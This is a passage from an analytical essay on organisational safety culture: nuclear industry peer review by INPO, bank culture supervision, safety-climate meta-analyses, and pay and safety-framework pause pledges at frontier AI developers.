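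Rewards can also prompt people to report problems, though most of the evidence concerns fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the American government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 41% of those in health care, where such rewards are often available, but only 14% elsewhere. Other differences between health care and other industries may explain part of that gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Those were prominent cases, and Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos observed in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that nobody had yet measured such consequences in a large sample.

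A small reward may make people less likely to report hazards. In a survey experiment with about 2,000 people, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found that payment could discourage reporting when people would otherwise have felt a moral duty to speak up, much as a small fine can lead people to treat an ethical question as a business one.

It is also harder to set a reward for a safety warning than for a report of fraud, because an accident that never happens leaves no money to recover. American car safety law avoids this problem by giving whistleblowers a share of the manufacturer's fines. In 2021 the regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported the company's handling of engine defects to it in 2016. Hyundai dismissed him that same year, so he lost his salary about five years before he received the reward.

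## Pressure from regulators and from other firms

Regulators can learn what happens inside a firm from employees' complaints. Regulators, and sometimes rival firms, also send their own people to look. Workplace inspectors mostly check conditions against rules, but examiners in nuclear power and banking also try to judge how well a firm is managed and to make its executives care about that judgment.

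### How nuclear operators police one another

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A valve had stuck in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that meeting government regulations did not guarantee safety, and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

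INPO has no legal power over its members. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* explains that a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits each plant every two years. The team spends two weeks watching people work and reviewing data, then lists strengths and areas for improvement. The plant's leaders must reply in writing. INPO also gives the plant a private rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (the best) to 5.

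Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations presents its plant ratings to the industry's chief executives at a meeting they must attend. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

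Rival companies take part because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. In an invented example, 50 companies own reactors, and an accident anywhere would cost each of them $500 million. The company that had the accident would lose a further $1.5 billion. One company's plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year, and spending $30 million a year would reduce that to 0.1%. This would save the company an expected $18 million a year, which is less than it would spend, so it has no financial reason to do it. But it would save the other 49 companies about $220 million a year between them, so they have a strong reason to put pressure on its chief executive.

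Ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored company that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. The financial incentive is probably modest. A saving of $1 million a year on premiums would be worth about as much as one day's output from a large reactor, so embarrassment in front of other executives may well matter more.

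### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO has less leverage over the industry than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, although StoneTurn, a consultancy, judged that it has in many ways as much. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described that history in a private letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. Austin (1988), the company's chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

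| Date | What outsiders did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and weak accountability | Drew up an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, 5 | Reacted defensively, in Pate's view |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticised management, and a senior official asked to meet the chief executive | Drew up a second improvement programme |
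| October 1986 | INPO raised the rating to 4 | Hired six outside engineers to improve operators' conduct |
| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down | Proposed a recovery plan that mostly dealt with the plant, not headquarters |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the rating to 5 again | Announced a reorganisation in October |

The NRC acted because it had learned that operators were sleeping on shift. The six engineers had told the company's managers about the operators' conduct, without success, before they went to the NRC. In the company's investigation, people described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

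INPO's evaluations had identified poor management more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings to the chief executive and chief operating officer changed little. The NRC's warnings also changed little until it closed the plant. Pate then went over the executives' heads. He briefed a committee of the board in August 1987, and in January 1988 he asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC. Both executives left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

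For *Hostages of each other*, Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change in the industry. He also thought INPO depended on the NRC, whose power to close a plant backed INPO's advice. Peach Bottom fits that view well. It is hard to tell from this case how much Pate's letter would have achieved at a plant that was still earning money.

Pate also objected to some of the remedies. The company planned so many independent monitors and review groups that he feared they would undermine line managers, and he thought operators had behaved worse because they resented the six engineers. He may have been right about the resentment, but those engineers were also the people who reported the operators. If the company had relied on line managers alone, the NRC might have heard nothing.

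### Better figures and no comparison group

American reactors improved greatly after INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, and reactors spent far more time producing power. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it spread lessons between plants that had previously learned little from one another. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies bought simulators and redesigned control rooms. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing American reactors inside and outside it.

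The cause of improvement at a single plant is also hard to identify. IBEW, an electrical workers' union, says Arkansas Nuclear One rose from a rating of 3 to 1 in two years, and credits better relations between the union and management. The NRC was inspecting the plant much more closely than usual during that period, so the improvement could have come from pressure from either body or from the efforts of the people who worked there.

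The chemical industry allows a better comparison because only some companies joined Responsible Care, the programme it launched in 1985. King and Lenox (2000) found that members reduced toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical firms, and attributed this to the lack of penalties for members that did nothing. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) linked membership to fewer accidents. Companies may work harder to prevent an explosion, which damages the whole industry's reputation, than to reduce routine pollution. These studies make it plausible that INPO reduced accidents, but INPO visits and rates every plant, which Responsible Care did not do in its early years.

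### Davis-Besse's good record

Kadak (2008) notes in *Operational Reactor Safety* that both INPO and the NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer. In 2001 the plant produced 99.7% of its maximum possible output, and its staff had worked 5.5 million hours without a lost-time accident. Meanwhile, acid was leaking from cracked tubes onto the reactor lid, where workers found the cavity in March 2002.

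There had been plenty of signs. Staff normally changed the filters on a radiation monitor once a month, but by 2001 they were changing them every day or two. In 1999 they had found rust in the filters and attributed it to corrosion elsewhere. Coolers that had needed cleaning about once a year needed it monthly. Staff could quickly remedy each problem and keep the plant running, which helps explain why its output looked so good.

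The owner's investigators interviewed more than 120 people to find out why nobody had understood the signs. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) blames managers who had concentrated on production since the mid-1990s and done only the minimum that regulations required. Staff came to assume a problem was not serious unless somebody proved it was, much as Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch. The investigators also noted that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety, but did not list this among the root causes.

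The investigators concluded that the procedures for finding and cleaning up acid at Davis-Besse would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. But the plant's general policies gave safety little support, and over the years the company had relaxed its requirement for detailed analysis of possible hazards. The failure therefore involved a gradual decline in the written rules as well as in people's habits.

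According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC's good opinion of the company led it to inspect the plant less and ask fewer questions about it. Inspectors knew about the acid deposits and the clogged filters but did not realise what they could mean. The NRC let the plant delay its shutdown even though the agency's own estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought that estimate was too low.

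INPO was not much of a check on the regulator's mistake either. In 1994 the NRC had answered criticism from the campaign group Public Citizen by saying that its assessment of Davis-Besse substantially agreed with INPO's. Such agreement is reassuring only if the two bodies would make different mistakes. Kadak thinks that INPO should have found the problem. INPO later warned, in a confidential report that leaked to the press, that other plants might also be putting production ahead of safety (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

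The Davis-Besse nuclear plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), the plant's owner agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency. Courts convicted two employees and put them on probation. The NRC also began looking for signs of a weak safety culture in its routine inspections.

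INPO now also monitors plants between visits. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes indicators built from data on plants' output, events and individual components. Continuous data make it harder for a plant to prepare for an inspection and relax afterwards. They would have helped at Davis-Besse only if they had included the number of filter changes.

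### The case for and against secrecy

INPO keeps its reports confidential. It told GAO's investigators that if the public could read about plants' shortcomings, plants would be less candid and managers would aim to meet minimum requirements instead of excellence. A similar argument supports confidential reports from pilots, but those protect one person who made a mistake, while INPO's secrecy protects a company whose neighbours might reasonably want to know that its reactor has the lowest rating in the country.

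GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the NRC had dropped about 12 public notices of possible safety problems over two years because INPO had already warned the industry. The NRC issued about 90 such notices a year. One of the dropped notices would have described relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. INPO's warnings reached plant operators but not the public, and GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

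Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a private body is replacing the regulator. In 1982 the NRC reduced its special inspections of plant management because INPO was making similar evaluations. In 1991 GAO found no sign that the NRC was still relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not copy them or base regulatory action on them. They also had to make sure that companies reported any serious problem INPO found.

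An industry body can also work against regulation. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the American Petroleum Institute resisted a rule that would have required complete safety management systems offshore. The institute both lobbies for oil companies and writes their standards. The commission held that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. INPO leaves lobbying to another organisation, which gives it less reason to play down problems, though its members still fund it. It has become a model for other industries, and *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) includes it among its lessons for AI.

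### Psychologists in the boardroom

Banks don't have an equivalent of INPO, but some of their regulators examine culture directly. After the financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), decided that checking figures was not enough and began to study how the leaders of banks, insurers and pension funds behaved. It had done about 50 of these examinations by 2015.

The examiners, who include organisational psychologists, look at how a board makes decisions, how its members talk to each other and how the chair or chief executive leads. They read minutes and other documents, send out surveys, interview directors and sit in on board meetings. Comparing these sources is the most useful part of the method. If every director writes in a survey that disagreement is welcome, but observers see the chief executive speak for most of a meeting without anyone objecting, the examiners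 can ask about the mismatch. They then discuss the pattern with the board and agree on changes.

DNB has found boards that overlook risks or barely discuss them. *De Nederlandsche Bank*, by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, describes a tendency towards "consensus and optimism", and a feeling among some people that dissent is unwelcome. It also says that DNB focuses less on how culture develops lower down in firms. This is a limitation because a more open boardroom may not change what a branch manager praises.

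Most evidence on the results of DNB's programme comes from people who took part. For *To catch a frisbee*, Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people at DNB, at the firms it oversees and elsewhere. Interviews can show whether directors found an examination useful, but not whether their bank became safer. In *From reflex to reflection*, DNB assessed its own programme and concluded that behaviour at banks had improved since 2011, but that directors should spend more time on reflection. During the same period, two of the largest Dutch banks had serious failures in their anti-money-laundering controls. ING paid €775 million for these failures in 2018, and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021.

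A board that knows psychologists are watching may also try to impress them. Past minutes and private interviews make this harder, though directors can learn what examiners like to hear. Examiners may also disagree about whether a quiet board is timid or in agreement. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, is wary of dwelling on culture for similar reasons. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he prefers to talk about behaviour and about governance, which affects it. His former colleague Mirea Raaijmakers told Starling Insights that people change only once they feel some pain, and gave Australia as an example.

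### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, over failures that included more than 53,000 late reports of large cash deposits at its machines. The banking regulator, APRA, appointed three people to find out what had gone wrong with the bank's governance and culture. They reported in May 2018 that years of financial success had made the bank's leaders complacent about risks that did not show up in the accounts. They also found that the board oversaw those risks poorly and that it was often unclear who was responsible for fixing a problem.

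The bank was also very collegial. The panel found that executives worked slowly towards agreement and seldom challenged one another. Pay did little to correct this, because senior people had rarely lost much of their bonus over bad outcomes for customers. One of the panel's 35 recommendations was that staff ask whether the bank should do something, as well as whether it could.

APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it carried out a plan to fix these problems, and an outside firm reported on its progress every quarter. Shareholders' money costs a bank more than borrowed money. If the difference was six percentage points, the penalty cost about A$60 million a year, less than 1% of the bank's profit of more than A$9 billion. But the penalty was public, and executives could end it only by satisfying the regulator. APRA removed half of it in 2020 and the rest in 2022.

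The bank completed its plan, but this is weaker evidence that its culture changed, because a bank can finish a list of tasks without changing how its executives argue. It had also appointed a new chief executive and paid a A$700 million penalty in 2018, while a public inquiry was exposing misconduct across the industry. Similar pressure worked less well at ANZ, another large Australian bank. APRA required ANZ to hold an extra A$500 million in capital in 2019 and had raised that to A$1 billion by April 2025 because of continuing weaknesses.

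### Personal responsibility in Britain

Britain has tried to make individual executives answer for such failures. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame because responsibility was shared so widely. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has needed approval from the regulators and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This written rule works by changing an incentive, since it settles in advance who is to blame.

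In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and many could not use their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had not done enough to make sure a supplier was ready, and regulators fined him £81,620 in 2023. They had fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job at the time.

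Such cases are rare, so the expected penalty for any one executive is small. The rules may still work by making people check the responsibilities they have accepted. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. An executive who fears a penalty may also spend more time recording reasonable steps than taking them, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference.

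In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime. The regulators planned to change their own rules in 2026, with changes to the law to follow. A firm with an unexpected vacancy would have 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, instead of having to get approval within that time. The government also wanted fewer senior posts to need approval in advance. These changes would mostly save time and would keep the duty to take reasonable steps.

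The more important proposal concerns people below that level, such as traders, advisers and many line managers. Banks have had to certify every year that these employees are fit for their jobs. The government proposed to remove this requirement from the law and let the regulators write a more flexible version. The loss may be small, because an annual certificate can easily become a formality. But if lighter checks make it easier for people with poor records to move between firms, the American research on financial advisers suggests that their new colleagues may behave worse.

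## Studies that compare several influences at once

A study of inspections can show that enforcement reduces injuries, but not whether spending the same money on training or on coaching line managers would have reduced them more. To compare influences directly, researchers measure several of them among the same workers, or pool many studies and compare the correlations.

### Knowledge, climate and leadership

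Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies in *Workplace Safety*. Safe behaviour correlated most strongly with knowing how to work safely (0.61) and being motivated to do so (0.57), followed by the group's safety climate (0.51) and managers' leadership (0.31). For accidents and injuries, group climate had the strongest correlation (−0.39), leadership had a much weaker one (−0.16), and the correlation for knowledge (−0.11) could easily be due to chance.

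"Leadership" here means how well managers lead in general. A line manager's attention to safety counts as part of climate, so the low figures for leadership don't mean that line managers matter little. Climate also correlated much more weakly with accidents when researchers compared individuals (−0.14) instead of groups. Christian and colleagues think shared perceptions have more influence than private ones. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because it mostly determines whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year, and it partly averages out over a group.

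In the researchers' model, these influences act in sequence rather than compete. Climate improves knowledge and motivation, which improve behaviour, which reduces accidents. Climate's total effect on behaviour is 0.33 in the model and behaviour's effect on accidents is −0.31, so climate's effect on accidents is about −0.10 (0.33 × −0.31). If the model is right, knowledge correlates more strongly with behaviour than climate does partly because it comes later in the sequence.

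Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between safety knowledge and voluntary safety activity, such as helping colleagues work safely, but training studies suggest that this exaggerates the effect of knowledge. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* pools 100 samples of workers in such studies. Training raised safety knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but voluntary safety activity by only 0.25. If knowledge caused all of the correlation, training should have raised the activity by about 0.53 (0.87 × 0.61), more than twice the actual figure.

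Christian and colleagues also divided safety climate into workers' opinions of its particular parts. This breakdown comes closest to comparing rules, rewards, managers and peers.

| What workers rated | Safe behaviour (individuals) | Accidents (individuals) | Accidents (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management's commitment to safety | 0.40 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Selection, training and rewards | 0.42 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
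| Safety policies and procedures | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Line manager's support for safety | 0.38 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Colleagues' support for safety | 0.40 | −0.19 | No estimate |
| Pressure of work | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Apart from those for work pressure, the figures in the first two columns are almost the same. Those in the last column differ more, but each comes from only three studies. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that rewards and colleagues matter more than written rules. It doesn't refute the claim either, because workers rated how good the procedures were, and people probably rate procedures higher when their managers and colleagues take them seriously. The row for rewards also includes training and selection.

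*Safety Climate and Injuries*, a later meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), shows how uncertain such figures are. In four studies that counted injuries after the survey, groups that rated their procedures highly had slightly more injuries (a correlation of 0.19), though with 96 groups this could be chance.

### Support, pressure and personality

Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with about 186,000 workers. They distinguished job demands, such as hazards and complicated tasks, from resources that help people cope, such as knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment. In every industry, a supportive environment explained more of the differences in burnout, engagement and safety than any other resource or demand. The most important demand varied by industry. But "supportive environment" combined leadership, social support and safety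 climate, so a firm can't use the result to decide whether to work on its managers or its crews.

*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) covers 136 studies of where safety climate comes from. Relations between people at work had the strongest link with safety climate, ahead of leadership and the organisation's general climate.

In *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, Morrow, Marmet and Barnes-Farrell (2009) surveyed 421 railway maintenance workers. Conflict between safety and output had a stronger link with safety behaviour than workers' views of how much managers and colleagues cared about safety. Their method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which it could enter the model, which avoids the problem with Kaptein's step-by-step results on codes of conduct. Yet work pressure had only a weak link with behaviour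 in the table above. The difference may come from what the surveys asked, since a busy worker can still work safely if nobody minds a delay.

Personality also matters, but apparently less than climate. In *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, Beus, Dhanani and McCord found that climate accounted for most of the explained differences in safety behaviour, and traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness for a smaller share.

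Recent work gives more reason to doubt that one ranking of influences holds everywhere. *Relationships between occupational stress and occupational safety* (2025), a meta-analysis of construction workers, found that the link between stress and safety behaviour varied by region. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) gathered 666 estimates from 157 studies for *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* because, in their view, nobody had yet critically examined how much training changes outcomes.

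### A survey of 63 nuclear sites

Most of these studies concern personal safety, but Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, looked mainly at how well nuclear plants operated. They compared each site's average score on a 2010 staff survey with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011, five of which are in the table. The survey covered 63 American sites, 97% of the total, and had 2,876 usable responses.

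| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Injury rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, and all 13 linked a better score to better performance. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. The correlations are modest, since even a correlation of −0.37 corresponds to only 14% of the differences between sites. But they are unusually good evidence that surveys measure something relevant to process safety, because most of the performance figures came from plant records and inspectors rather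 than the people who answered the survey.

The weak results for injuries are consistent with Texas City, where a good injury record was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. But the correlation of −0.25 is nearly as large as some of the significant ones, so the study doesn't show that culture and injuries are unrelated.

The survey had nine parts, including management's commitment, line managers' responsibility for safety and the quality of training. It did not separate these influences well, because sites that scored well on one part usually scored well on the others. The score for management's commitment correlated at 0.98 with the overall score. The management part also covered whether the plant rewarded people for reporting problems, so it mixed incentives with leadership.

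When Morrow and colleagues put all nine parts into one model, sites where staff said safety came before production appeared to have more complaints to the regulator in 2011, whereas the simple correlation had linked this response to fewer complaints. Such reversals are common when measures in the same model are nearly identical, and 63 sites are too few to separate their effects reliably.

### Injuries that change the answers

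Someone who likes the company may rate its safety climate highly and also remember following the rules, which would create a correlation even if climate had no effect. In the studies of individuals that Christian and colleagues used to test for this bias, 92% of the measures of behaviour and injuries were workers' own reports.

This bias may be small for injuries. Climate correlated at −0.20 with injuries in medical and official records and at −0.13 with injuries that workers reported themselves, the opposite of what the bias would produce. The self-reported correlation could be weaker because some workers conceal injuries. But for safe behaviour, 30 of the 31 samples relied on workers' own accounts, so there was almost no other data to check them against.

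Injuries can also lower people's opinion of safety at their workplace. Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries before the safety climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries correlated with a group's climate at −0.29, and climate correlated with later injuries at −0.24. Given the number of groups, the two figures are too close to tell which effect is larger. For individuals, 32 samples compared climate with past injuries, but they found only one study that measured later injuries.

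Counting later injuries doesn't fully solve the problem, because a dangerous workplace tends to stay dangerous. Suppose climate only reflects past injuries and has no effect on later ones, and a group's injury rates in successive years correlate at 0.8. Climate would then correlate with later injuries at about −0.23 (−0.29 × 0.8), almost the figure Beus and colleagues found. Injury rates in small groups are probably less stable than that. If they correlate at 0.4, the correlation between climate and later injuries would be only −0.12, so climate could have some effect of its own.

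The questionnaires also make the results harder to interpret, because many include questions about how dangerous the job is, and a job like firefighting is dangerous under any management. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more of these irrelevant questions had stronger correlations with past injuries.

Several of these problems affect *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* (2025), which reports interviews with 1,203 workers on Ethiopian building sites. The odds of having been injured in the past year were 2.3 times as high among workers with poor compliance, 2.2 times as high among those without training and 1.5 times as high among those who rated the climate poorly. Climate had the weakest association of the three, but the model held compliance constant, so the figure leaves out any benefit climate has through better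 compliance. The injuries also came before the interviews, so some workers might have rated the climate poorly because they had been injured.

Studies that follow people for years are better but rare. Only 12 of Christian and colleagues' 90 studies did so. Morrow and colleagues describe one by Neal and Griffin (2006), who followed hospital staff for five years. Better group climate preceded stronger motivation and then safer behaviour, which preceded fewer accidents the next year. Climate itself did not predict the next year's accidents, perhaps because its effect was too indirect to detect in 33 groups.

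### A rule that every plant follows

Comparing plants can't show the value of a rule that all of them follow, and it understates the value of a rule that most of them follow. In an invented example, a plant with a careless crew and without the rule has 20 injuries a year. The rule would prevent eight of them and a careful crew would prevent four, so the rule is twice as effective. Half of plants have careful crews, whether or not they have the rule.

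| Plants with the rule | Average injuries per plant | Differences explained by the rule | Differences explained by crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 59% | 41% |
| 99% | 10.1 | 14% | 86% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0% | 100% |

As more plants adopt the rule, injuries fall but the rule explains less of the difference between plants. Once every plant has it, its measured contribution is zero, even though abolishing it would cause eight more injuries a year at each plant.

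American reactors are close to the bottom row, because they all operate under the same regulator's requirements. The nuclear survey therefore can't measure the effect of those requirements. Answers to one part of the survey also varied little between sites. Staff gave an average of 6.54 out of 7 to statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the answers had little relation to most measures of performance. Morrow and colleagues suspect that people give flattering answers about themselves. Even if the answers were honest, such small differences could explain little about performance.

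The same limit applies to the comparison of managers with firms in financial advice, since national rules covered all of them. It does less to explain the result for codes of conduct, which had no detectable link with behaviour in the ethics-code meta-analysis. If 87% of firms have a code, a weak correlation is only about a third smaller than it would be if half of them had one. To measure the value of a universal rule, researchers have to study what happens when firms adopt it, when it changes, or when only some people follow it.

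### Staffing, budgets and reporting lines

Andrew Hopkins, the sociologist who studied safety bonuses, argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. In *Organising for Safety* (2019) he advises firms to change who reports to whom and who controls the money, instead of running campaigns to change attitudes. Before its disasters at Texas City and Macondo, BP gave its business unit managers wide freedom and held them responsible for profit. An engineer who wanted to stop production often had to persuade someone whose results would suffer. After Macondo, BP created a central safety department whose head reported to the chief executive and whose staff could intervene in operations.

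Staffing is the easiest example to follow. If a refinery's procedures require 50 hours of checks a week and the crew has 40 hours for them, at least 10 hours of checks won't get done, whatever the bonus or the crew's attitude. At Texas City, one operator was running the controls of three units on the day of the explosion because BP had cut a second post some years earlier.

*Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (2026), a review of safety climate questionnaires, finds that they commonly cover an organisation's safety resources and working conditions as well as its management and the involvement of workers. A low score may therefore partly measure a shortage of staff or equipment.

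The usual reply to Hopkins is that people choose structures, and their culture affects what they choose. BP, for example, set up its powerful safety department after a catastrophe had changed its leaders' priorities. Executives who regard safety staff as a nuisance can let them report directly to the chief executive but give them too little money to do the job. This is a fair point about where structures come from, but once a structure exists, it can still affect how people behave, including those who would not have chosen it.

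Changes from outside a firm are a better test because they depend less on the firm's own culture. Pilots reported far more incidents once their reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, although they still worked for the same airlines. Boeing's experience suggests that reorganising staff may not be enough, because its unit members could still face retaliation after the company separated them from its design engineers.

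## Rewards, colleagues and rules inside frontier AI developers

Researchers have surveyed staff at nearly every American nuclear site, but nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders learn about these companies mainly from share filings, company policies and people who resigned, lost their jobs or posted their opinions online. These sources cover pay and written rules fairly well, but not how an ordinary team decides whether a model is ready.

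### Pay in company stock

Staff at these companies receive much of their pay in stock. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, when it had about 4,000 employees (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). After adjusting for inflation, that is about six times what Google's staff received around the time it went public. OpenAI's total stock compensation was about 46% of its revenue. Stock rewards staff for raising the company's value, and careful work may or may not do that.

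Employees normally earn their stock in stages the longer they stay, which is called vesting. At most start-ups, someone who leaves within a year gets none of it. OpenAI dropped that one-year wait in December 2025. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, attributes the change to competition for researchers. It also means that someone who leaves on principle in their first year gives up less stock.

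Unvested stock adds to the cost of losing a job. The mechanic with the faulty clamp faced a 2% chance of dismissal, which meant an expected loss of $600. For a researcher with $3 million of unvested stock, the same chance would mean an expected loss of $60,000. That figure is probably too high, because a rival developer might replace much of the stock to hire the researcher, but a rival is less likely to do so if the researcher left with a reputation for leaking.

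Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI is preparing to list too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports from Anthropic's October filing that outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, and that holders could not yet exercise about half of that amount. The filing does not show how evenly the options are spread among staff. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to 365.

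For those months, many employees hold shares that are worth a fortune but that they can't yet sell, and bad news about the company would reduce their value. The shares resemble a banker's deferred bonus, but apparently without the threat of cancellation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports two conditions on chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 share award, the passage of time and the listing itself. A catastrophe would presumably cut the share price, but that would penalise careful employees who still held stock as much as reckless ones.

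No frontier developer appears to have published a scheme that ties staff pay or promotion to AI safety. The closest example is Microsoft's scheme for computer security. In 2024, after a government review board called its security culture inadequate, the company linked part of its senior executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. An AI developer could copy this, but it would have to choose what to measure. If it rewarded staff for having fewer incidents in which models misbehaved, it would give them a reason not to report incidents, just as bonuses for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting injuries.

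Anthropic has instead tried to keep financial interests out of some top-level decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and employees receive a class of shares that carries votes on a few. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the final check on the trustees own a great deal of stock, though many of them also joined because they worry about AI.

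### Safety frameworks and the pledges to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. In some early frameworks, companies pledged to stop development if their safeguards fell behind their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, finds in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned such pledges. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing unilaterally, but now commits only to considering a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do.

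The companies' reasons are mostly about rivals. When Anthropic revised its framework in early 2026, it argued that stopping development on its own could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast the field moves. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind has argued that its safeguards can protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

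The argument about rivals depends on how much their risk would rise if one developer stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, or about 3% in total. If one stops and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to 2%. Stopping makes things worse only if each rival's risk then rises above 1.5%, perhaps because they take over its customers and researchers and hurry to use them. That could happen, but it is a prediction, and every developer can make the same one about its rivals. Reviewers for the index think such conditions encourage a collective race to the bottom.

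On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down more generally only if the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible if holding back one unsafe model is different from slowing development overall. The promise will be easier to judge when keeping it would require the company to give up a launch.

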